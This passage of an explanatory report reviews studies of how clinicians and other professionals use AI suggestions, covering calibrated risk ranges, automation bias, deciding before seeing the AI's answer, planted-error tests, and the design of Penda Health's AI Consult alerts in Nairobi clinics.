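Calibration alone does not make a probability useful. If 5 per cent of all trauma patients need blood, a system that gives every patient a 5 per cent chance is perfectly calibrated but does not help in choosing whom to treat. The probability also has to be separate from the tone of any explanation because, as Marusich and colleagues note, a language model can write more or less persuasively regardless of how confident it is. They also cite their own earlier experiment, in which people made better decisions when shown the model's uncertainty along with its prediction than when shown the prediction alone.

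People may still respond badly to an exact number. *Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) proposes replacing it with a few ranges, with boundaries based on decision theory. Suppose a bank should approve any loan with at least a 50 per cent chance of repayment, but an officer who distrusts the AI approves only when it predicts at least 70 per cent. The officer will wrongly reject applicants who score between 50 and 70. If the screen shows only that an applicant scores above 50, the officer can't tell which applicants are in this group. Applicants above 50 may have an 80 per cent chance of repayment on average, in which case the officer approves them all.

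Dreyfuss and Hoong tested the simplest version, with a single cut-off, on 150 loan officers, underwriters and processors. One group saw no AI output, another saw the exact score, and three others saw only whether the score was above 30, 50 or 70 per cent. The 50 per cent cut-off worked best, as the theory predicted. That group was 6 percentage points more accurate than the group without AI and 4 points more accurate than the group with exact scores, and it decided about 7 per cent faster than the latter.

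The right cut-off depends on the cost of each mistake. The experiment rewarded every correct decision equally, which is why the line was at 50 per cent. If missing a needed transfusion is ten times as bad as giving a needless one, a physician who relies only on the estimate should transfuse when

10p > 1 − p

which means when p is above 1/11, or about 9 per cent. A line at 50 per cent would be dangerous here, however neat it looked.

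A single line also hides information that an expert might need. The loan specialists knew nothing useful that the AI did not, but a physician may notice a new sign of bleeding. Suppose the sign triples the odds that a child needs blood. A child whose estimate was 5 per cent rises to about 14 per cent and should get blood, while a child whose estimate was 1 per cent rises only to about 3 per cent and should not. If the screen showed only "below 9 per cent" for both, the physician could not tell which child should get blood.

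Three ranges would solve this problem. Below about 3 per cent, the new sign would not justify a transfusion by itself. Between 3 and 9 per cent it would, and above 9 per cent the physician should already be considering one. Three ranges keep some of the simplicity of the tested version and let the physician use what they know, but Dreyfuss and Hoong did not test them in that experiment.

A record of past performance can help people decide where to direct their attention. Fok and Weld describe someone who knows that a system rarely gives false positives, and so can accept its positive suggestions and examine the negative ones more carefully. Similarly, photographers override a camera's automatic exposure in snow because they know it often fails there. The record has to show which errors the system makes and on what kinds of case, because an overall accuracy figure, such as 90 per cent, would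 not support either habit.

### A recommendation or information alone

Mastrianni and colleagues used the two versions of DecAide to test whether trauma staff do better with a recommendation or with information alone. They recruited 35 surgeons, physicians and advanced practice providers from six health organisations. Each person judged 12 simulated cases based on real children. A recorded voice described the injury and the examination findings in about a minute and a half, and participants could answer until 30 seconds after it ended. Their decisions included whether the child needed a blood transfusion and whether the child needed neurosurgery.

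Each participant worked through three cases with no support, three with the information display, and six with the information display and recommendations. The researchers simulated the AI to control its mistakes, and made nine of each participant's 12 recommendations correct. After excluding one participant for technical problems, they had 816 decisions to analyse. The odds ratios below compare the odds of a correct decision, so a number above 1 favours the first arrangement.

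| Comparison | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Information alone against no support | 1.26 | 0.79 to 1.98 |
| Information and recommendation against no support | 1.80 | 1.21 to 2.70 |
| Information and recommendation against information alone | 1.44 | 0.96 to 2.14 |

Only the advantage of information and a recommendation together over no support was statistically significant. Before adjustment for differences between cases and participants, accuracy was about 56 per cent without support and about 65 per cent with both. Neither display made people slower.

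The experiment did not rule out a benefit from information alone. It had 204 decisions with information alone and 408 with recommendations, so it was less able to detect a benefit from information. The confidence interval for information alone ranges from slight harm to almost a doubling of the odds. The experiment also did not show that adding a recommendation is better than leaving it out, because the difference between the two displays could be due to chance.

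It is also unclear how the recommendations helped. They appeared only when the recording ended, and in 134 of the 408 decisions the participant had already answered and moved on. After seeing a correct recommendation, participants changed a wrong answer to the right one only 15 times. Whether a recommendation was correct had no significant effect on accuracy, which is surprising if participants did better by following good advice.

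Some of the advantage also seems to have appeared before the two displays differed. Among people who settled on their final answer while the recording was still playing, before any difference appeared, 64 per cent were right in cases with recommendations and 55 per cent in cases with information alone. This comparison excluded people who later corrected a wrong answer, which inflated the first figure, but only 16 answers changed in that way. The rest of the gap might be due to chance or an easier mix of cases. People might also have paid closer attention because they expected to compare their answer with a recommendation.

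Mastrianni and colleagues suggest that a conflicting recommendation made people reconsider a decision in a way that a list of findings did not. One emergency physician said that even a wrong recommendation could be useful because "it forces me to stop and think". A surgeon found the same experience "discomfiting". Eighteen of the 35 said that they considered the recommendations, and 12 ignored them. (When a suggestion should appear is a separate question, since a late one may come after the person has decided.)

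Wrong recommendations did little visible damage. In 71 decisions, a wrong recommendation appeared while people were still working on the case. They ended with the wrong answer in 34 of these, but in 26 of the 34 they had chosen it before the recommendation appeared. Only two decisions changed from a right answer to a wrong one. These people were mostly trained specialists who knew the system could make mistakes, and no real child was at risk, so hospital staff might behave differently.

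### Showing evidence for more than one option

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) objects that a bare recommendation gives people no further help with the decision. He proposes *evaluative AI*, which presents evidence for and against several options and leaves the person to compare them. For the breathless patient in the respiratory study, the screen could list fever and a patch on the X-ray as evidence for pneumonia, and swollen ankles as evidence for heart failure. It could also list the evidence against each diagnosis.

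A thought experiment by Fok and Weld gives a reason to show evidence for the alternatives as well as for the suggestion. A person has to find the nearest of three exits from a maze. If the system draws only the route to its preferred exit, the person can confirm that the route is valid but not that it is the shortest. Fok and Weld predict that showing the routes to all three exits would help much more. Diagnosis is often similar, because a finding that fits pneumonia may fit heart failure just as well. But their prediction is a conjecture, and people can measure the length of a route much more easily than the strength of medical evidence.

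A balanced layout can mislead too. Three reasons on each side may suggest an even choice when one reason is decisive. If the display leaves out the correct diagnosis, comparing the others carefully will not help. A balanced layout also takes longer to read. When Mastrianni and colleagues designed DecAide, they tried a layout that separated the findings for and against an intervention, but several physicians preferred versions that highlighted abnormal readings and changes over time.

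Another approach is to show fewer facts but choose them for each patient. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) analyses systems that select a few facts from a record and make no recommendation. Because the facts come straight from the record, the person can check them, which is not always possible with a language model's summary. The algorithm could still mislead by leaving out something important.

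The effect of an omission depends on how people interpret it. Guo and Spiess distinguish a *sophisticated* reader, who considers why the algorithm chose these facts, from a *naive* one, who takes each fact at face value and makes a best guess about the rest. Suppose a screen highlights a child's fast pulse but not their blood pressure. A sophisticated reader who knows the screen always highlights abnormal readings will infer that the pressure is normal. The inference is right if someone measured the pressure, but dangerous otherwise. Guo and Spiess prove that a selection designed for sophisticated readers can work arbitrarily badly for naive ones, and they recommend designing for the naive reader.

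They illustrated the theory with data on about 1,500 homes in the Minneapolis area. When they chose up to ten facts separately for each home, simulated readers' loss was less than half what it was with a fixed list. Ten well-chosen facts also worked better than all 43 facts other than the price. These results may depend partly on the model's assumption that the algorithm has all the information about the case. Hospital software lacks some information, such as whether a child is bleeding internally, and real physicians may not reason like either type of reader.

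In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) studied how physicians use different pieces of information from AI. They observed and interviewed six intensive care teams, then asked 25 physicians to think aloud while deciding how to treat difficult sepsis cases. Their displays combined eight types of cue, including unusual features of the case, what other clinicians had done, and a recommended plan. One display let physicians choose a plan and see the predicted risk that the patient would then need a second-line drug.

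Some of the cues helped physicians resolve contradictions in the case, while others led them to consider alternatives or favour a particular plan. Physicians valued a cue when it was relevant to their decision and gave them new information. Designers can use these findings to match a cue to a purpose, but the findings concern how physicians reason, and a cue that changes their reasoning does not necessarily improve the treatment.

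Designs also differ in when they provide information. Zhang and Reicherts (2025), in *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI*, observe that AI tools commonly propose a complete solution for the user to accept, reject or edit. *Process-oriented support* instead provides information throughout the task. For example, if a flight crew may have to divert (land somewhere other than the planned airport), a conventional tool might rank the alternatives when the crew asks for help. A process-oriented tool would track nearby airports during the flight and show when fog closes one or when the plane no longer has enough fuel to reach another.

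The crew would already know which airports were available when a passenger fell seriously ill, so they could consider facts the software lacks, such as which city has a suitable hospital. Sivaraman and colleagues cite Zhang and colleagues' research with pilots, which explains how pilots might benefit from a system they know can't capture every detail of their decision. This supports giving crews information they can use in their own way, but it doesn't establish that they would choose better airports.

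### A card for one transfusion decision

The findings can guide the design of a single suggestion. Suppose a car has hit an eight-year-old, and the team has just checked the child's airway and breathing. The patient details and past results below are invented. The card uses the three ranges from the earlier example, so one new sign of bleeding could justify a transfusion.

| Field | What the card shows | Basis |
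|---|---|---|
| Decision | "Blood transfusion: you decide. The system will not place an order." | Untested |
| Recommendation | "Not yet. Examine the abdomen now." | Information with a recommendation beat no support in the trauma experiment; adding a next step is untested |
| Estimate | "Chance of needing blood: middle range, 3 to 9 per cent" | One cut-off helped loan specialists; three ranges are untested |
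| Readings | "Pulse 128, up from 112 six minutes ago. Blood pressure 102/64, steady. Measured one minute ago." | Physicians preferred to see abnormal readings and changes; information alone had no significant effect |
| Missing data | "Abdomen not examined. This does not mean that it is normal." | Untested; motivated by the theory of naive readers and by clinicians' response to missing scores |
| For and against | "For: rising pulse, hit by a car. Against: steady blood pressure, warm hands." | Untested on trauma staff; based on evaluative AI |
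| Source | The sentence of the hospital's protocol that applies, with its date | Untested; based on the verifiability argument |
| Past record | "The system advised waiting for 400 similar children. Nine needed blood." | Untested; only three of 19 physicians asked for the model's performance |

When the card lists the missing data next to its recommendation, the physician can override the recommendation more easily because they can point to the fact behind their decision. If the physician examines the abdomen and finds it rigid, they have learned something the estimate did not include. Assuming this sign triples the odds, an estimate of 5 per cent becomes about 14 per cent, and the physician should order blood even though the card's recommendation is "not yet".

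DecAide's current model could not supply this estimate, because it predicts which children will receive blood rather than which will need it. Physicians would first have to review past charts and decide which children had needed blood, then check the estimates against those decisions. The hospital should also decide openly how much worse it considers a missed transfusion than a needless one, since the 9 per cent threshold depends on that ratio.

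The record on the card shows how often "not yet" has been the wrong advice: for nine children out of 400, or about 2 per cent. Those nine might also be 15 per cent of all similar children who needed blood, a more alarming figure that matters to a hospital choosing a system. The 2 per cent figure is more relevant to the physician at the bedside, who already has the advice to wait. It should be based on children like this one, because a low error rate among teenagers with broken arms would be poor evidence about a young child hit by a car.

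The card leaves out a written rationale because, in the experiments with language models, such rationales made people follow suggestions more often without making their decisions more accurate. The evaluators' mistaken rejections are especially concerning for a card that advises against treatment. The card instead gives the physician a short list of facts for and against, which can be checked but could still draw attention away from the child.

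Eight fields are probably too many for someone with 30 seconds to decide. The card could show the first five immediately and the other three at a touch. Before using the card, the hospital could give staff old cases with different fields removed at random and compare how often they miss a needed transfusion or order a needless one. It should remove any field that does not reduce these errors, even if the staff like it.

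## Do people catch wrong suggestions, and does deciding first help?

No matter how clear the transfusion card is, the physician still has to notice when its advice is wrong. Researchers measure how often professionals notice such errors by planting some in a system's output and counting how many the person checking it misses.

In 2025, Biro and colleagues tested whether physicians catch errors in AI-drafted replies to patient messages sent through a clinic's website. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 drafts and could edit each one before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained errors. Physicians missed two thirds of these on average, and only one physician corrected all four.

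Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four errors. One draft misspelt a medicine, one gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination, and one missed signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to a stomach virus. Only five of the 20 physicians noticed this error, although the child's symptoms were typical. Afterwards, 90 per cent said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75 per cent thought the drafts were safe to use.

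The experiment was small, and no physicians answered the messages without a draft, so we do not know how many would have missed the same signs unaided. Still, a reviewer who catches a third of the errors is a weak safeguard. In the earlier example of the agent clearing a clinic's storage, it would be worth asking a manager that unreliable before deleting irreplaceable patient records, but not before deleting an ordinary folder.

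Wrong advice can also be worse than none. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, clinicians chose the right antidepressant treatment 35.7 per cent of the time without a recommendation, 29.9 per cent with a wrong one and 38.4 per cent with a correct one. The improvement with correct recommendations could be due to chance. If these averages are accurate, a system would have to be right more than about 68 per cent of the time for its recommendations to help these clinicians.

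### When patients' recoveries contradict the AI

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians would correct a faulty AI system if they could see what happened to their patients. In two experiments, 223 physicians imagined treating a rare disease with an unproven drug. The AI system had labelled half of their 60 fictitious patients "highly sensitive" to the drug and half "lowly sensitive". The physicians decided whether to treat each patient and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

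The patients' labels were unrelated to their recovery. In the first experiment, 70 per cent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 per cent without it. In the second, 70 per cent recovered either way, so the drug had no effect. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates.

| | Drug works equally well for everyone | Drug does nothing |
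|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 105 | 118 |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Lowly sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Effectiveness rating, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Effectiveness rating, "lowly sensitive" | 51 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, physicians' use of the labels helped make the labels look correct, as in the radiotherapy example. The average physician treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 of the 30 "lowly sensitive" ones. At the recovery rates above, about 19 of the first group and 14 of the second would recover, only because more of the first group got the drug. To discover this, a physician had to compare treated and untreated patients with the same label, but only about three "highly sensitive" patients went untreated.

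In the second experiment, the evidence was easier to read. About 21 of the 30 patients in each group recovered. The average physician left 19 "lowly sensitive" patients untreated and saw about 13 of them recover, but still rated the drug 47 for that group. Feedback might work better if the software made the comparison for the physician, for example by showing that 8 of 11 treated patients and 13 of 19 untreated ones had recovered. Vinas and colleagues did not test such a display.

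Vinas and colleagues recruited their physicians online and relied on them to report their own profession. The physicians knew nothing about the disease and had no medical histories to consult. The researchers acknowledge that following the label could be sensible given this uncertainty, since doctors learn to follow established protocols unless they have a strong reason not to. The experiments also had no group that saw labels from a source other than AI. Members of the public had made the same mistakes in an earlier version that did not describe the labels as AI-based, so the problem may be trust in labels generally.

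### Fewer people say "I don't know"

People who realise that they don't know the answer can order a test or ask a colleague. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro tested whether AI advice makes people less likely to admit that they don't know. In five experiments, 3,132 people recruited online were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that the AI nearly always got wrong, so following its advice would rarely help.

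In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 6 per cent. In a repeat, the figures were 44 and 3 per cent. When the researchers offered no money for accuracy, people with AI were correct about 9 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for people without it. In the experiment that measured confidence, people without AI or payment for accuracy averaged 30 out of 100, and those with AI averaged 76.

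Financial stakes helped a little. In one experiment, people gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and saw a reminder of this with every question. Those with AI then declined to answer 8 per cent of the questions, compared with 2 per cent when nothing was at stake. They also asked for advice less often. But people without AI declined 41 per cent. Based on the rates of right and wrong answers, the average person would have lost about 36 cents over the six questions with AI and about 3 cents without it. The results were similar when the advice appeared automatically.

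These experiments show what can happen when advice is bad, but not how often that happens in practice. Answering more questions would be reasonable if the AI were usually right, but Marcoccia and colleagues did not test such an AI. A confident wrong answer from a friend might have had the same effect. Still, a physician who stops noticing their own uncertainty may not order the test that would have exposed the AI's mistake.

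### Recording an answer first

The usual remedy is to ask people for their own answer before showing them the AI's. This is a form of *cognitive forcing*, a design that makes people think before they accept a suggestion. Clinicians use other forms, such as checklists and a pause before settling on a diagnosis.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, explain why deciding first might help. Examining every suggestion takes effort, so people tend to form a general opinion of the AI and use that to decide whether to follow it. Seeing the AI's answer first can also pull their own judgement towards it. People who have to answer first must look at the case itself, and if the AI then disagrees, they have a reason to look again.

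Buçinca and colleagues asked 199 people online to choose a substitute for the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in photographs of meals. Some people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to click to see them, wait 30 seconds, or answer first. People followed wrong suggestions less often with these three "cognitive forcing" designs, but they still followed some. They gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this most, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more. The main comparison grouped the three designs together, so it supports cognitive forcing in general more than deciding first in particular.

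An early pilot study of physicians was less encouraging. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, 50 general practitioners diagnosed skin lesions and then saw what they believed was AI advice. When the advice was right on everyday cases, the share of correct diagnoses rose from 73.6 to 86.8 per cent. When it was wrong, deciding first did not stop many doctors from abandoning their answers. The share of correct diagnoses fell by 24 percentage points, and the doctors became more confident.

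Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) compared the two orders directly in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. They asked 48 people to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They call all the participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. Everyone learned beforehand that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in its developers' tests. In the experiment, its advice was right for nine of the first ten sounds, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. The researchers also paired each of the last ten sounds with a picture of a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

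Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard the sound. The others heard the sound and answered, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. Accuracy across both groups fell from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last. Deciding first did not improve accuracy overall. In the last block, people who decided first were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw the AI's answer first.

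That gap amounts to about one extra mistake in every ten sounds. The change in accuracy across the blocks differed between the two groups, and the difference was statistically significant. But judging from the averages and spreads that Schlicker and colleagues report, the gap in the last block, taken alone, could be due to chance. The trial is therefore better evidence that deciding first didn't help than that it did harm.

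The accuracy of participants' unaided first answers did not fall significantly as the AI got worse, so people could still classify the sounds about as well as before. But they then gave up correct answers because the AI disagreed, and from the second block onwards their accuracy with the AI was lower than that of their first answers. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned that the system had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when the researchers asked directly about changes.

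### Why people give up a correct answer

People's confidence in their first answers fell faster than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the AI's advertised accuracy led people to doubt themselves instead of the system. That could be reasonable. Suppose a physician working alone classifies 75 per cent of heart sounds correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. There are only two possible answers, so whenever the physician and the AI disagree, exactly one of them is right.

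| AI's accuracy | Disagreements per 100 sounds | Chance that the physician is right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 27 | 11% |
| 90% | 30 | 25% |
| 60% | 45 | 67% |
| 50% | 50 | 75% |
| 0% | 75 | 100% |

A physician who disagrees with the AI but believes the 96 per cent figure should usually switch to its answer, because their own has only about one chance in nine of being right. If the AI's accuracy has fallen to 60 per cent, switching is usually a mistake. Recording an answer first shows the physician that there is a disagreement, but not who is right. The physician needs other evidence to settle it, such as a heart ultrasound or feedback showing that the AI is no longer as accurate as its makers claimed.

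If physicians record their answers before seeing the AI's, the hospital can count how often the two disagree, even if it doesn't know the correct diagnoses. In this example, a fall in the AI's accuracy from 90 to 50 per cent would raise disagreements from 30 to 50 per 100 sounds. One physician might not notice the increase over ten sounds, but a department that reads several hundred a week would. A change in the mix of patients could also cause such a rise, so the rise would be a reason to investigate but wouldn't prove that the AI had malfunctioned.

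Schlicker and colleagues also think that hospitals and developers are better placed than busy physicians to detect malfunctions. They add that assessing cases independently may help physicians keep their diagnostic skills. Deciding first could therefore be worthwhile even if it does not improve the decision at hand.

### The cost of rejecting good advice

A design that makes people more sceptical can also make them reject correct suggestions. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed images of the ear, saw an AI recommendation and then gave a final diagnosis. Across 1,300 assessments, they corrected 384 initial errors and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones.

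The clinicians initially disagreed with the AI in 499 cases. They accepted its recommendation in 395 of these, and their final diagnosis was right 96 per cent of the time. They rejected it in the other 104 and were right in only 33. Professors who rejected the advice were right in 11 of 26 cases, but junior residents in only 8 of 48. When a clinician's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, the clinician kept the right answer about 30 times and abandoned it 13 times. More scepticism might have preserved some of those 13 answers, but it would also have put at risk many of the cases in which the AI corrected a clinician's mistake.

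In the other 33 cases where a correct answer became wrong, the clinician had initially agreed with the AI, so contrary advice cannot explain those changes. Asking people to answer twice may lead some of them to change a correct answer.

Whether cognitive forcing helps depends partly on how accurate the system is. Let a be its accuracy on a yes-or-no question. Suppose that forcing makes people reject an extra share g of its wrong suggestions and an extra share l of its right ones. Accuracy improves only if

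(1 − a) × g > a × l

Suppose people correct 20 per cent of the system's wrong suggestions and replace 5 per cent of its right ones with wrong answers. If the system is right 90 per cent of the time, they gain 2 correct answers per 100 cases and lose 4.5. If it is right only 60 per cent of the time, they gain 8 and lose 3. A hospital may still accept the net loss with the more accurate system if following a wrong suggestion does far more harm than rejecting a right one.

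The trauma experiment with DecAide suggests a similar trade-off. Staff had often answered before the recommendation appeared. Wrong recommendations did little damage, but correct ones fixed few mistakes.

### Hiding the AI's answer from both readers

The AI's answer can also improve a decision without influencing anyone's judgement. *Five Degrees of Separation* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of combining people and AI. In one, people saw the AI's advice along with the case. In another, they answered first and could then revise. In a third, called *displacement*, the first person never saw the AI's answer. If the AI disagreed with that person, a second person assessed the case independently and the majority decided.

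Displacement was the most accurate arrangement for MRI scans (87 per cent), X-rays (89 per cent) and endoscopy (85 per cent). Showing the advice with the case was the most accurate for electrocardiograms (82 per cent), which record the heart's electrical activity. Cabitza and colleagues conclude that no arrangement is best for every task.

To illustrate how displacement can work, suppose each reader is right 80 per cent of the time, the AI is right 85 per cent of the time, and their errors are unrelated. The first reader and the AI are both right in 68 of 100 cases. They disagree in 29, and the second reader gets about 23 of those right. That makes about 91 correct answers, more than either a reader or the AI would get alone. The benefit will be smaller if all three tend to struggle with the same cases.

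Some of the benefit may come from adding a second person rather than from hiding the AI's answer. A fair test would add a second person to the other arrangements too. Displacement also changes who has decision authority. On a yes-or-no question, the AI's answer prevails only if at least one of the two people independently agrees with it. But the AI and the second person can outvote the first physician, so the hospital has to decide beforehand whether the vote is binding and who is responsible for the result.

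### When there is little time

A second reader is rarely practical in a trauma room, and even short delays add up in other settings. A physician who handles 60 messages a day would spend half an hour waiting if each draft appeared after a 30-second delay. Writing a full answer before seeing the draft would remove most of the reason for having drafts.

People can miss errors even when they have enough time. Participants in the heart-sound trial could replay each recording as often as they liked but still followed wrong advice. Marcoccia and colleagues cite experiments by Shaw and Nave in which people who consulted a faulty AI became less accurate and more confident. Neither time pressure nor incentives eliminated that pattern.

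A clinic could ask a narrower question before showing a draft, such as "Could this patient need care today?" Answering would take a few seconds and direct the physician to the patient's message. It might have helped with the blood clot and the child with ketoacidosis, though not with the misspelt medicine or the vaccination advice. Software could check those two against current lists. Biro and colleagues did not test this question. Physicians who answer it 60 times a day may start to click "no" automatically.

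### Training and planted errors

Teaching physicians about AI does not seem to be enough to protect them from its mistakes. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. One group received suggestions without errors, while researchers inserted serious mistakes into some of the other group's suggestions. The second group did significantly worse. Everyone had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether untrained physicians would have done worse still.

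A warning about the specific recommendation may help more. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 72 physicians with AI training to see ChatGPT's recommendations with or without two cues. The first cue was ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test. The second was an accuracy rating for each recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic light. The researchers calculated this rating from the ratings of three other language models. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than those who did not (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

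The cues showed physicians where to look harder, which neither general training nor a first answer does. But the trial tested both cues together, so it can't show which one helped. Other models may also detect mistakes that researchers inserted more easily than natural ones, because models trained on similar data may make the same natural mistakes. A green light on a mistake the other models missed could make a physician less careful.

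These studies planted errors to measure how often people notice them. A hospital could also plant errors in routine work to keep its staff alert, but none of the studies tested whether that works. The hospital would need software that stops planted errors from reaching patients and tells physicians immediately afterwards what they missed. The results would be more useful for judging a department than an individual. If a physician catches 10 of 30 planted errors, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 50 per cent.

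Biro and colleagues think physicians may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound, Medical Economics reports. But four of the 18 drafts contained planted errors, so if a system makes a serious mistake in only one message in 200, physicians will probably catch a smaller share of its mistakes than they did in the experiment.

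## How did one suggestion feature work in live clinics?

Most of the experiments so far used written cases, simulations or planted errors. AI Consult is one of the few suggestion features that researchers have followed from early design to a randomised trial with real patients. It belongs to Penda Health, which runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. The clinics rely on clinical officers, who study for three years and complete a supervised internship. They see patients of every age, often with no specialist to consult.

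### From answering requests to checking notes

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda developed the tool. In the first version, introduced in February 2024, a clinician clicked a button in the patient's electronic record, chose a topic and received comments from a large language model. Clinicians used it in about 60 per cent of visits. Penda's quality team checked 100 cases and found no unsafe advice, but found that clinicians had ignored correct advice in many of them.

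*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger and less reassuring review, in which physicians examined 1,469 records from July to September 2024, before the second version existed. The advice matched local guidelines in 99 per cent of cases, but the physicians identified harmful recommendations in 115 visits (7.8 per cent), and 67 of these recommendations appeared in the final notes. In 118 visits, the clinician's first draft contained a risk that was fully removed in the final notes. At a rate of 7.8 per cent, Penda's sample of 100 would almost certainly have included some harmful advice, so the two groups of reviewers probably applied different standards.

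Advice on request also cannot help clinicians who do not suspect a problem. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a visit in which the later version gave advice automatically. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. She got an alert to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard an abnormal sound and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri says she would otherwise have sent him home.

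### Choosing the moment

The second version, introduced in January 2025, runs in the background and comments without being asked. Penda first considered checking the record when the clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy. Testing showed that this was too late, because the clinician had often already explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Checking too early doesn't work either, because a half-written note always looks incomplete. Penda settled on checking the record each time the clinician leaves one of five fields: the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and medicines.

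With this timing, clinicians enter a diagnosis before the tool comments on it. This resembles the "answer first" designs in the experiments but adds no step. The tool's comments on earlier fields can still hint at a diagnosis, and Penda did not compare this order with any other.

The triggers could cause a loop of red alerts. If a red alert about an earlier field appeared while a clinician was typing, acknowledging it counted as leaving the current field. The tool then checked the unfinished entry and could produce another red alert, which the clinician also had to acknowledge. Penda found this in testing and changed the software so that acknowledging an alert no longer triggered a check.

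Advice also has to arrive before the clinician moves on. Penda chose OpenAI's GPT-4o partly for its speed, although slower reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, can do better on difficult medical questions. When clinicians at all the clinics began using the tool, their simultaneous requests slowed it considerably. Penda rewrote parts of the code and brought the average response time below three seconds. Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, so Penda coached them to write during the visit.

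### Green, yellow and red

Each response has a colour, a reason and an action to consider. The last column of the table shows how often independent physicians found a treatment error in visits where the tool's final response about treatment was that colour.

| Colour | Meaning | What appears | What the clinician must do | Visits with a treatment error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | No concern | A tick | Nothing | 34% |
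| Yellow | Moderate concern | A bell | Nothing, but can open it | 54% |
| Red | Possible serious harm | A pop-up | Acknowledge it before continuing | 68% |

The clinician decides in every case. In one example, a clinician prescribed the antibiotic metronidazole for a toddler with diarrhoea, although the stool test had shown no parasites. A red alert listed the test result as a reason to stop the drug, and the clinician removed the drug. The clinician could instead have acknowledged the alert and kept the prescription.

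Penda's first design had only the red pop-ups. Testing showed that clinicians also needed to hear about less serious problems without being interrupted, so Penda added the bell. It added the green tick because clinicians who saw nothing waited in case an alert was about to appear. The tick shows that the check has finished, but reading it as approval would be a mistake, because about a third of the treatment plans that ended on green contained an error. Physicians also found errors in the choice of tests in roughly 30 per cent of visits, whatever the colour.

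Penda sets the thresholds in the written instructions it sends to the model with each case, which define the colours and give worked examples. In one example, a four-year-old has a high fever and a severe headache, and the notes do not mention a stiff neck. The right answer is red, because the child might have meningitis. Penda also used examples to make the tool give a red alert when no vital signs were recorded. In early tests, however, the tool gave red alerts for so many missing details of patients' histories that Penda made the threshold for those details more lenient.

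Clinicians can discuss and correct a threshold written in words, but it is harder to keep consistent than a number. For a patient with a breathing complaint, the published instructions class a missing breathing rate as yellow in one place and red in another.

Alerts remained common even after these adjustments. Clinicians received about seven or eight responses per visit, counting all three colours. Early in the 2025 study, the first check of at least one field came back red in about 45 per cent of visits. Penda adjusted the thresholds by watching how clinicians reacted and did not estimate the value of information for each kind of alert.

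### Getting clinicians to respond

Penda also ran the tool silently for clinicians without access to it, to compare the alerts they would have seen with those other clinicians saw. It measured the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the tool's last response about at least one field was red. At first this was 35 to 40 per cent whether or not clinicians could see the alerts. Penda then arranged coaching by colleagues and told clinicians how their rates compared with others'. The rate fell to 20 per cent among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40 per cent among the rest.

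The measure helped Penda find clinicians who were not reading the alerts, but it also counts every justified disagreement as a failure. One clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even though the notes recorded that the patients were vomiting everything they swallowed. A clinician might also clear an alert by adding a sentence to the notes without changing the treatment. By the end, the 10% of clinicians with the lowest rates left no visits in red, which could reflect excellent care or automatic compliance.

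Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits in which a first check came back red also fell, from 45 to 35 per cent. Korom and colleagues think these clinicians had learned to avoid common mistakes. They may also have learned what to write in the notes to avoid a red result. Testing them later without the tool would help show how much of the improvement was a lasting skill.

### The quality study

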